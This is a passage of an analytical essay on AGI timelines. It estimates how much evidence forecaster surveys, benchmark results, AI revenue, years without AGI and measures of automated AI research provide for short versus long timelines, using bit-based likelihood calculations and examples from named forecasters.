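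The choice of respondents matters more than any of this. AI Digest promoted the survey through Twitter, its mailing list and its own contacts. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and three-quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Ninety per cent expected human-level AI by 2040, so about four in five members of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and at most about 40 respondents expected it as late as Erdil does. The survey mostly compared people who expected human-level AI in 2028 with people who expected it in 2035. It provides very little evidence about people who expect it in 2065, who might forecast lower scores or, like Erdil, accept similar scores but think they mean less.

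Lifland notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its next survey, that the previous survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively indicate" that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030. This argument is too weak even as a rough guide, because people who expect human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so it would support their dates equally.

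The best individual results also favour neither side. Jonas Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo, who are all at the AI Futures Project and have short timelines, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Cotra, whose timeline had been longer than Kokotajlo's, finished third. The three AI Futures Project forecasters lost the most ground where progress was slower than they expected, on SWE-bench for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for the other two. They gained on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected.

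Predictions that people volunteer in public seem less accurate than the survey's. Taylor found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's abilities, and noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. A survey that asks everyone the same questions reduces this problem, but does not remove it when people choose whether to take part.

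### A wider gap over three years

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared groups that were further apart, over a longer period. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how the experts and superforecasters did on the first 38 questions to resolve. The experts had put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 at 9%, and the superforecasters at 1%. Both groups had also forecast three benchmark scores and the date of an Olympiad gold medal. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

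| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Evidence for the experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 bits |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 bits |

The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on better language models. If they had been independent, they would add up to 6 bits, or odds of about 65 to 1, far more than any of the public bets yielded. The true total may be closer to the 1.9 bits from the medal alone. Even so, the group that thought early AGI more likely forecast AI much better over those three years.

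I would put most of that down to knowledge of the field.

The experts followed AI for a living, while a superforecaster in 2022 might never have looked at the trend in MMLU scores. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. A rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than individual forecasters in both groups. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, but it did not check this for AGI dates.

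### The 2026 expert panel

By 2026 the superforecasters had caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May. Participants forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. This is stricter than the 50% rate METR usually quotes, and gives much shorter horizons.

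| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which an 80% horizon of 8 hours is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The forecasts for December are within half an hour of each other, but the dates for eight-hour tasks are up to nine years apart. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 doublings. The public's two medians imply that each doubling will take about seven years, compared with nearly three years for the experts and a little over one for the superforecasters. METR's trend had been one doubling every four months, and at that rate tasks would reach eight hours by the middle of 2027. Few members of the public can have meant to forecast such an abrupt slowdown, and they probably answered the two questions separately.

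The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast for December and came close to those of the other two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar pattern in a late 2025 round, when benchmark results had already outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. When results surprise every group by about the same amount, they do little to show which group's view is more accurate.

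Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for AGI, which the panel defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028, nineteen years before AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 could also give 2028 for the software tasks.

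The institute compared experts, superforecasters and the public, which is a poor substitute for comparing people with early and late AGI dates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found much less disagreement between the groups than within them. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Similar medians can therefore hide differences between people with early and late AGI dates.

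Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030, which let them separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy concerned the effects. Under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts forecast economic growth of only about 4% a year, compared with the 30% that Barnett's definition of transformative AI required. A person could therefore expect rapid progress and still have a very long timeline on Barnett's definition.

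### Revenue as a test

If near-term benchmarks only weakly separate the groups, revenue looks like a promising alternative. It has no fixed maximum, AI companies cannot train their models on the answers, and Erdil named it as the evidence that most changed his view. The 2025 respondents also underestimated it by a factor of 1.9, and only 58% of those who gave an 80% range had the true figure inside that range.

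Part of that miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the later starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly half the error. The rest arose because forecasters underestimated growth, which was 4.8 times. Cotra also underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion, though people usually expect technologists to be too optimistic. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about revenue and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

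Revenue can help separate short from long timelines only if the two groups forecast it differently. Suppose Ana's median forecast had been $20 billion and Ben's $14 billion, and each had given an 80% chance to the range from half their median to twice it. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a result of $30 billion would be about twice as likely on Ana's forecast as on Ben's, which is about one bit of evidence in her favour. Before the result was known, the question's expected evidence would have been about 0.3 bits, roughly ten times that of the 60–50 question. But Epoch AI's scores by timeline group cover only the benchmarks, so it is unknown whether respondents with shorter timelines forecast revenue more accurately.

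The two groups may not have forecast the next year differently. Kokotajlo's forecast of an ordinary economy until superintelligence does not depend on high revenue, and Erdil's long timeline is compatible with a very large AI industry. Both sides also changed their views in the same direction when revenue surprised them. Erdil shortened his timeline, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites the rapid growth of coding agents' revenue among the signs that progress had been faster than its forecasters expected.

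The AI Futures Project has since added revenue to its model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes three separate estimates of when the automated coder will arrive, based on revenue, time horizons and how much AI speeds up programming, then combines them. It gives revenue less weight than the programming speedup because it is less clear what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder. The same uncertainty limits how well revenue can test the two groups' views. If one group thinks $500 billion a year means AGI is close and the other thinks it means a successful software industry, reaching that figure will do little to show which is right.

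Cotra forecast combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. The Business Times' August figure for OpenAI was over $40 billion, and Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Those two alone total $105 billion, with five months of growth still to count, although the Anthropic figure rests on an unnamed source. Her benchmark forecast has been closer. She predicted a best score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167.

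In her third forecast, she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that extending the trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this figure because recent progress might be faster. A month later she was already revising her view of AI's abilities upwards. The forecast may never resolve, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring.

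AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and resolves at the end of the year. It repeats the questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion and adds one on how much AI speeds up its users' work. If AI Digest splits the revenue answers by timeline this time, the results will show whether people who expect AGI soon also forecast higher revenue for the year.

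## How little a year without AGI changes

Short- and long-timeline forecasters do give different probabilities that AGI will arrive in a given year. By the definitions most of them use, it has not arrived yet. Each year without it favours the longer timeline, but only slightly, and what forecasters learn about AI that year often matters more.

### What one year is worth

The calculation is simplest if each forecaster's hazard stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived then halves with every median that passes, so a forecaster with a median of m years gives one year without AGI a probability of 2^(−1/m). A forecaster with a longer median of M years gives it 2^(−1/M). The evidence for the longer timeline is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them:

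1/m − 1/M bits.

With medians of 4 and 40 years, a year without AGI provides 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225 bits of evidence for the long timeline. An onlooker who began at 50:50 between the short and long timelines would be at 46:54 after one year and 31:69 after five. Reaching ten-to-one odds in favor of the long timeline requires 3.32 bits, which would take nearly 15 years.

The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the shorter median. Even someone certain that AGI will never arrive would gain only 0.25 bits a year over the four-year forecaster. If the shorter median is 13 years, as Cotra's was in 2023, a year without AGI favours the 40-year forecaster by only about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take 64 years to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the 40-year forecaster.

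In November 2023, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was four years away, and Erdil's was 40. Almost three years have passed since then. Assuming constant hazards, three years without such AI give 0.675 bits of evidence for Erdil's forecast, enough to lower the onlooker's credence in Kokotajlo's from 50% to 39%.

That figure is probably too high because a constant hazard spreads the evidence too evenly. It implies that Kokotajlo saw a 16% chance that AI would be able to replace nearly all remote workers within a year of the dialogue, when GPT-4 was the leading model. If he gave the first three years a total of 25% instead of the implied 41%, those years have provided about 0.34 bits of evidence, half as much as a constant hazard implies. The total over four years is more reliable. Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, so if that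 date passes without AGI, the evidence will favor Erdil's forecast by 0.91 bits, almost exactly what the formula gives.

Future years without AGI may be more informative than past ones. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that no good measurement now counts against the early arrival of transformative AI, and that forecasters "are flying blind". While such measurements existed, even a person with a short timeline could be fairly sure that transformative AI would not arrive in the next twelve months, so a year without it was only weak evidence against their view. Christiano thinks that timelines of one to four years are now consistent with the trends. If each forecaster assumes a constant hazard, one with a two-year median would lose 0.475 bits to one with a 40-year median for each year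 without AGI, and would be behind by ten to one after seven years.

### How far a forecaster's own median moves

When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster has to discard the probability they gave to that year. Their median then moves later, just far enough to pass half as much probability as they discarded, which leaves equal probability on either side.

How far a year without AGI moves a forecaster's median date depends on the shape of their probability curve. With a constant hazard, the expected wait never gets shorter, so the median moves a full year later. If the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 20 years, the median moves six months. If the forecast is a bell curve centred 30 years ahead with a standard deviation of five years, one year without AGI moves the median by less than a second, and 20 such years move it by about two months, so the forecaster could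 reasonably give almost the same date for two decades.

Kokotajlo's published curve has an early peak and a long tail. Forethought divides it by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without AGI, 72% of his probability will remain, and his new median will be about spring 2033. His median in January 2026 was December 2030, so three years without AGI would push it back by a little over two years. It would still be about four years away, as it was when Ord described the curve.

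A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for the automated coder. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen if timelines lengthened. The probability would then be spread over more of the later years, when the project expects computing and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

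### An onlooker who takes both views seriously

Most people have not settled on a single forecast. The next table shows the case of an onlooker who starts by giving equal weight to the four-year and 40-year forecasts and learns only that AGI has not arrived.

| Years without AGI | Weight on the short timeline | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median wait from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.8% | 10.4 years |
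| 1 | 46% | 8.3% | 11.7 years |
| 3 | 39% | 7.2% | 15.2 years |
| 5 | 31% | 6.2% | 19.5 years |
| 15 | 9% | 3.0% | 34.7 years |

Five years without AGI provide only 1.1 bits of evidence, yet they push the onlooker's median date 14 years later. The median started in a stretch of years to which neither forecast gave much probability, so a modest change in the weights moved it a long way. The short timeline still has a 31% weight, so the large shift in the median does not mean it has been refuted. The chance of AGI in the next year, which falls by less than a third, is a better measure of how much the onlooker has learned.

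Both forecasts have a constant hazard, but the hazard in the table falls. This is because years without AGI make the onlooker think it more likely that AGI is hard.

### Seventy years of failed trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast almost entirely on this effect. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He treated each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance that the next one succeeds is

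1/(N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the chance the person gave to the first year, and v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly they hold that estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the yearly chance starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

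Setting N to 2 and v to 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, it gives an annual chance of 1/66 after 64 years without success, and a 20% chance by 2036. It also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejected those estimates because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, partly by comparing AGI with other technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build.

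On that estimate, 70 failed years had lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370 by the start of 2026. One more would lower it to 1/371. Since the person never thought success in any one year was likely, they learn little from a failure. Even so, their median date for AGI moves two years later for every year that passes, because with one virtual success, each failed year adds a year to the median wait.

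Davidson's overall forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It also counted trials by growth in the number of researchers and in computing, and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. He concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of that below about 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

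The choice of trial matters more now than it did for most of those 70 years. One of Davidson's definitions counts each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system as a trial. If that computing quadruples in a year, the year contains about 140 trials, so a recent year without AGI counts as many more failed trials than a year in the 1970s. But faster growth also brings more trials in the future, and Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 was higher when he counted trials this way.

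The framework leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is getting there. Davidson lists this as a weakness and notes that it made his 2021 forecasts for the next few years too high, since AI was then nowhere near AGI. But because it leaves these out, the framework is a useful benchmark for judging how much of a forecaster's revision is due only to time passing without AGI.

### The calendar and the news

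People with access to the news have revised their forecasts far more than the isolated forecaster would. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs its authors' past medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, although AGI did not arrive in that period. The next table continues the record, using the later update for April 2026.

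| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, provided it hadn't already arrived, were constant, a year without AGI would account for one of those years. For the rest he cited an argument by Lifland and a colleague that large gaps remain between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He thought the slowing returns from training ever larger models had probably made him receptive to this argument. By November he was saying things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

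Some of the revisions in the table reflect work on the forecasts themselves. Lifland moved to 2033 partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their model, and to 2035 after seeing early results from its replacement. Neither change required a new development in AI, so someone who treated each new median as new evidence about the world would be counting changes to the model as evidence.

The direction had reversed by April 2026, when the AI Futures Project reported that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. The lower requirement removes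 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, if every doubling takes equally long. Three months without AGI would have moved a constant-hazard median three months later, so the other evidence had to move it several times as far in the opposite direction.

In August the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and began to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. So if companies pause training, as OpenAI did in September, and AGI fails to arrive, the project can reasonably say that its forecast was not fully tested. The project titled its 10 November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

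Wiblin's review, recorded in July, shows how one person weighed a year's news. He had published an explanation of why timelines were lengthening just as they began to shorten. Five things then moved him towards earlier AGI:

- Useful AI agents had arrived about a year before he expected.
- AI companies' revenue had exploded.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research.
- The Mythos model was about three months ahead of the trend.
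- Running models for longer had turned out to cost less, relative to human labour, than he had thought.

METR's time horizons had kept doubling every four months, as he had expected, so the most-watched chart in the field did not change his forecast.

AI's poor performance at messy work pushed him toward a longer timeline. For example, an AI managing a café in Stockholm had spent most of its $18,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs with no means of cooking them. He would take a profit from such a business as a major sign that AGI was near. On balance, he shortened his timeline by about one year.

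He also notes that the measured trend did not change with people's moods. Epoch AI's index of general capability began rising faster in September 2024 and kept that pace while forecasts lengthened and then shortened again. GPT-5 was on the trend, although the public regarded it as a flop. Forecasters may have reacted partly to each other and to how impressive the latest product felt. If so, neither shift in their forecasts was as informative as it looked.

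Larger groups have also moved their forecasts earlier after a year without AGI. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared timeline forecasts, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2041 in February 2023 and 2031 a year later. By July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for its first general AI system. The forecast had moved between one and two years later in nearly two and a half years without AGI. If forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have moved later by the full period, so other evidence had on balance shortened the forecast a little.

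AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer barely changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, the median was more than 60 years later, a much larger difference than between any two of the surveys.

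### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, partly because well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who names a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, but Ord points out that among equals the other person does so half the time. The experts' own forecasts are also broad. In a set of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord suggests averaging the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil as a reasonable start.

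The first reason is strongest for an outsider with no strong view of the arguments. Someone who has found a flaw in another person's model has reason to give that model less weight. But even Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have argued about timelines for years, have moved towards each other since 2023, with Kokotajlo's forecast shifting later and Erdil's earlier. The passage of time without AGI can explain only Kokotajlo's shift.

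A year without AGI is only weak evidence against a broad forecast. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance within three years and 20% within five. Even a rival who was certain it would not arrive would outscore him by only 0.15 bits if three years passed without it, and 0.32 bits if five did. This is an advantage if he is right about how much anyone can know, but it also means that years without transformative AI can hardly show that he is wrong.

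Narrow forecasts are easier to test. In February 2025 Amodei wrote that AI resembling a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means a 95% chance and 2030 ends without it, a forecaster with a constant hazard and a median of 2045 would gain about 4 bits over him, a likelihood ratio of more than ten to one. Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 can be tested sooner, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects it to be clearly false by the middle of that year. According to the essay, some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50% and others do not. If the prediction is wrong, Anthropic would lose at most 1 bit if its probability was 50%, and at most 0.32 bits if it was 20%.

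Ord expects many people to treat the end of 2027 as a refutation of *AI 2027*, although its authors meant it as an illustration rather than a sharp prediction. On the curve Ord describes, a 2027 without AGI would count against Kokotajlo's forecast by less than half a bit. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had already compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median of its new one and reported the difference as a delay.

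## Whether automated AI research would be the first observation to separate them

An observer learns little from a year without AGI. But many short timelines, including Ana's, depend on AI speeding up its own development, and that should be visible before AGI arrives. If AI research fails to accelerate, Ana loses her main reason for expecting AGI soon. If it accelerates enormously, Ben has to explain why he still expects AGI to be decades away.

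Real forecasters divide in much the same way. Wiblin lists four uncertainties that he thinks separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who expect it 15 to 25 years from now. Two concern AI research directly. One is how many of a researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and the other is how much faster research would then go. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic, based on unusually wide access to the company's internal data. The estimate moved many people towards shorter timelines, though Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

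### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose a company hands all its research to AI and buys no more chips. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Two numbers determine whether this process speeds up or slows down.

One number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. It is low if good ideas quickly get harder to find. The other number, a, describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number makes research 2^a times as fast. That is twice as fast if a is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if a is 0.5, because the researchers are waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

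Each doubling of software efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, and the AI researchers work 2^a times as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long, and successive doublings get quicker only if

a × r > 1.

The table shows how much depends on a when r is 2.

| a | a × r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71% |
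| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 115% |

A loop that eventually runs down can still speed research up sharply at first. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with the equivalent of a million, its research would go about eight times faster even if *a* were 0.3, since 1,000^0.3 is about 8. The gain would then slowly fade. So only continued acceleration on a roughly steady supply of chips, not a single jump in speed, could show that the loop sustains itself.

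People who expect computing power to limit the gain are in effect saying that a is small. Wiblin, setting out their case, says Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. An AI researcher told him that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, yet the field has only kept up its old pace. He also reads Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview as implying that computing power matters more to the company's research than staff numbers do.

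The growth in staff is weaker evidence against the loop than it seems. In the formula, research effort that grows by a steady percentage each year makes efficiency double at a steady rate, whatever the value of r. Both sides should therefore have expected a steady pace while companies were hiring. Estimating r would require counting how many times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its progress might only double in speed, or might become 10 or 20 times faster.

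Narayanan and Kapoor raise a doubt about r. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but that it's unclear how much of that work becomes progress. Researchers crowd into popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades, and new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk for AI research, as for everything else. Automated researchers trained on the same literature could well share the same blind spots, but neither side has measured whether they do.

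### Four measures of automation

People often treat four different observations as though each showed that AI was automating its own development. The forecasts in this table are typical of each side, but not everyone on that side agrees with them.

| Observation | Short-timeline forecast | Long-timeline forecast | Where the two separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Nearly all, soon | Nearly all, perhaps a little later | Hardly anywhere |
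| Share of research tasks that AI leads | Nearly all within a few years | Rises quickly, then stalls on choosing directions and judging results | The last tasks |
| Research uplift | Many-fold | Limited by computing and by work AI does badly | Above the limit that computing would impose |
| Overall pace of progress | Keeps accelerating | One gain, then a steady or slowing pace | Any further acceleration after the first |

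### Code

According to Wiblin, Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude now writes 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. This does little to separate the two sides. Suppose Ana had given a 95% chance to AI writing most of a leading company's code by mid-2026, and Ben had given it 85%. The news would then be 0.16 bits of evidence for Ana's view over Ben's. If AI had failed to do it, that would have been 1.6 bits of evidence for Ben's view, so Ana risked more on the test than he did.

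The Decoder describes scenarios that Anthropic has sketched. In one, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people still decide what to build. In another, AI develops its own successors. Claude could write every line of code in either scenario. The larger output has already moved Anthropic's bottleneck to code review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it.

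Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate the research uplift from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. A standard economic model illustrates this kind of inference. If researchers spend a third of their time on code, and continue to do so when AI makes their coding eight times as productive, their output doubles, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If they spend half their time on code, their output rises to 2.8 times its original level.

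If every research project needed a fixed amount of code, and other work took half of a researcher's time, code that took no time to write could at most double the amount of code merged, as a reader of Kwa's note pointed out. Given the eightfold figure, researchers must be using more code per project, so the uplift depends on how valuable the extra code is. Another reader wrote that when code became easier to produce, people tested more product ideas, but good ideas turned up about as often as before. Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

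Code could still matter more than this suggests. Lifland, commenting on Second Thoughts, writes that everyone agrees AI needs other skills to automate AI research completely. The dispute is over whether those skills come quickly once AI can program. Some people expect automated programmers to help build the missing skills, or expect coding skill to carry over well enough to the rest of the job. Evidence about how well AI does the rest of the job would test this better than another rise in AI's share of the code.

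### Tasks that AI leads

Anthropic began publishing data on automated AI research in September 2026, when *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

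Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at level 3 or above on more than 90% of the work and at level 5 on none of it.

The index depends heavily on Claude's own judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A lenient grader could easily turn 15% into 26%, but it would have more trouble producing most of the rise from under 1% to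 26% if it graded both months in the same way.

Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not imply much acceleration. If the index measured shares of working time and AI did its 26% instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from tasks that AI assists with but does not lead.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolates the index's trend. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Todd finds that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is reasonable for the middle of the curve, and Ben would dispute only its end. Automating the first three-quarters of the tasks shows little about the remainder if people have kept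 the hardest tasks for themselves.

Choosing what to research is one of the tasks most likely to remain for people. Anthropic collected cases in which its researchers had gone in a direction they later thought wrong, and found that Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that it is easier to beat people on a list of their own mistakes. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. AI judged both comparisons. If AI proposed something better more than half the time on decisions picked at random, with people judging after the results were in, that would be strong evidence for Ana, because computing would be the only bottleneck Ben could still cite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing 20% of a set of published results to nearly all of them in fifteen months, but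 reproducing results is an easier skill because somebody has already chosen the question.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The intern is compatible with Erdil's forecast that AI will help engineers a lot but choose directions badly, but an automated researcher would be very hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI set and checked the intern goal itself, so an outsider would want somebody else to check whether it reaches the researcher goal.

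### Uplift

Research uplift compares the speed of research with AI to the speed the same people would reach without it. Nobody can observe the second speed, because no company runs a copy of itself without AI, so researchers estimate uplift, most easily by asking staff.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an argument by Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Wiblin likewise says that past results suggest people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This possibility matters to the dispute over timelines because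 forecasters could observe such a speed-up before full automation.

The Indian Express reports that by autumn, in informal Slack polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already said how he would respond to a large uplift, in an essay titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Uplift is a good crux because a forecaster can commit to a number in advance, as Greenblatt did. It is hard to use because, although the reported 12 is well above his 4, people will go on arguing over whether staff are actually that much more productive.

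Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI progress overall had gone about 65% as fast as its own scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted, but it gave uplift a score of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from lowering their estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025. They believed it had since risen about as steeply as they had forecast.

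Suppose, for illustration, that the forecasters had believed AI was speeding up research by 10% in April 2025 and forecast 22% for early 2026. They then decide that the true figures were 0% and 12%. The speedup has risen by 12 points, as forecast, but measured from the old starting point of 10% it has covered only 2 of those 12 points, which gives a score of 17%. A sceptic who took that score as a sign that the loop was failing would have misunderstood what it measured. The forecasters still had to admit that their estimate of the speedup in 2025 had been wrong, and Lifland called the speedup more of an educated guess than an observation.

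### The overall pace

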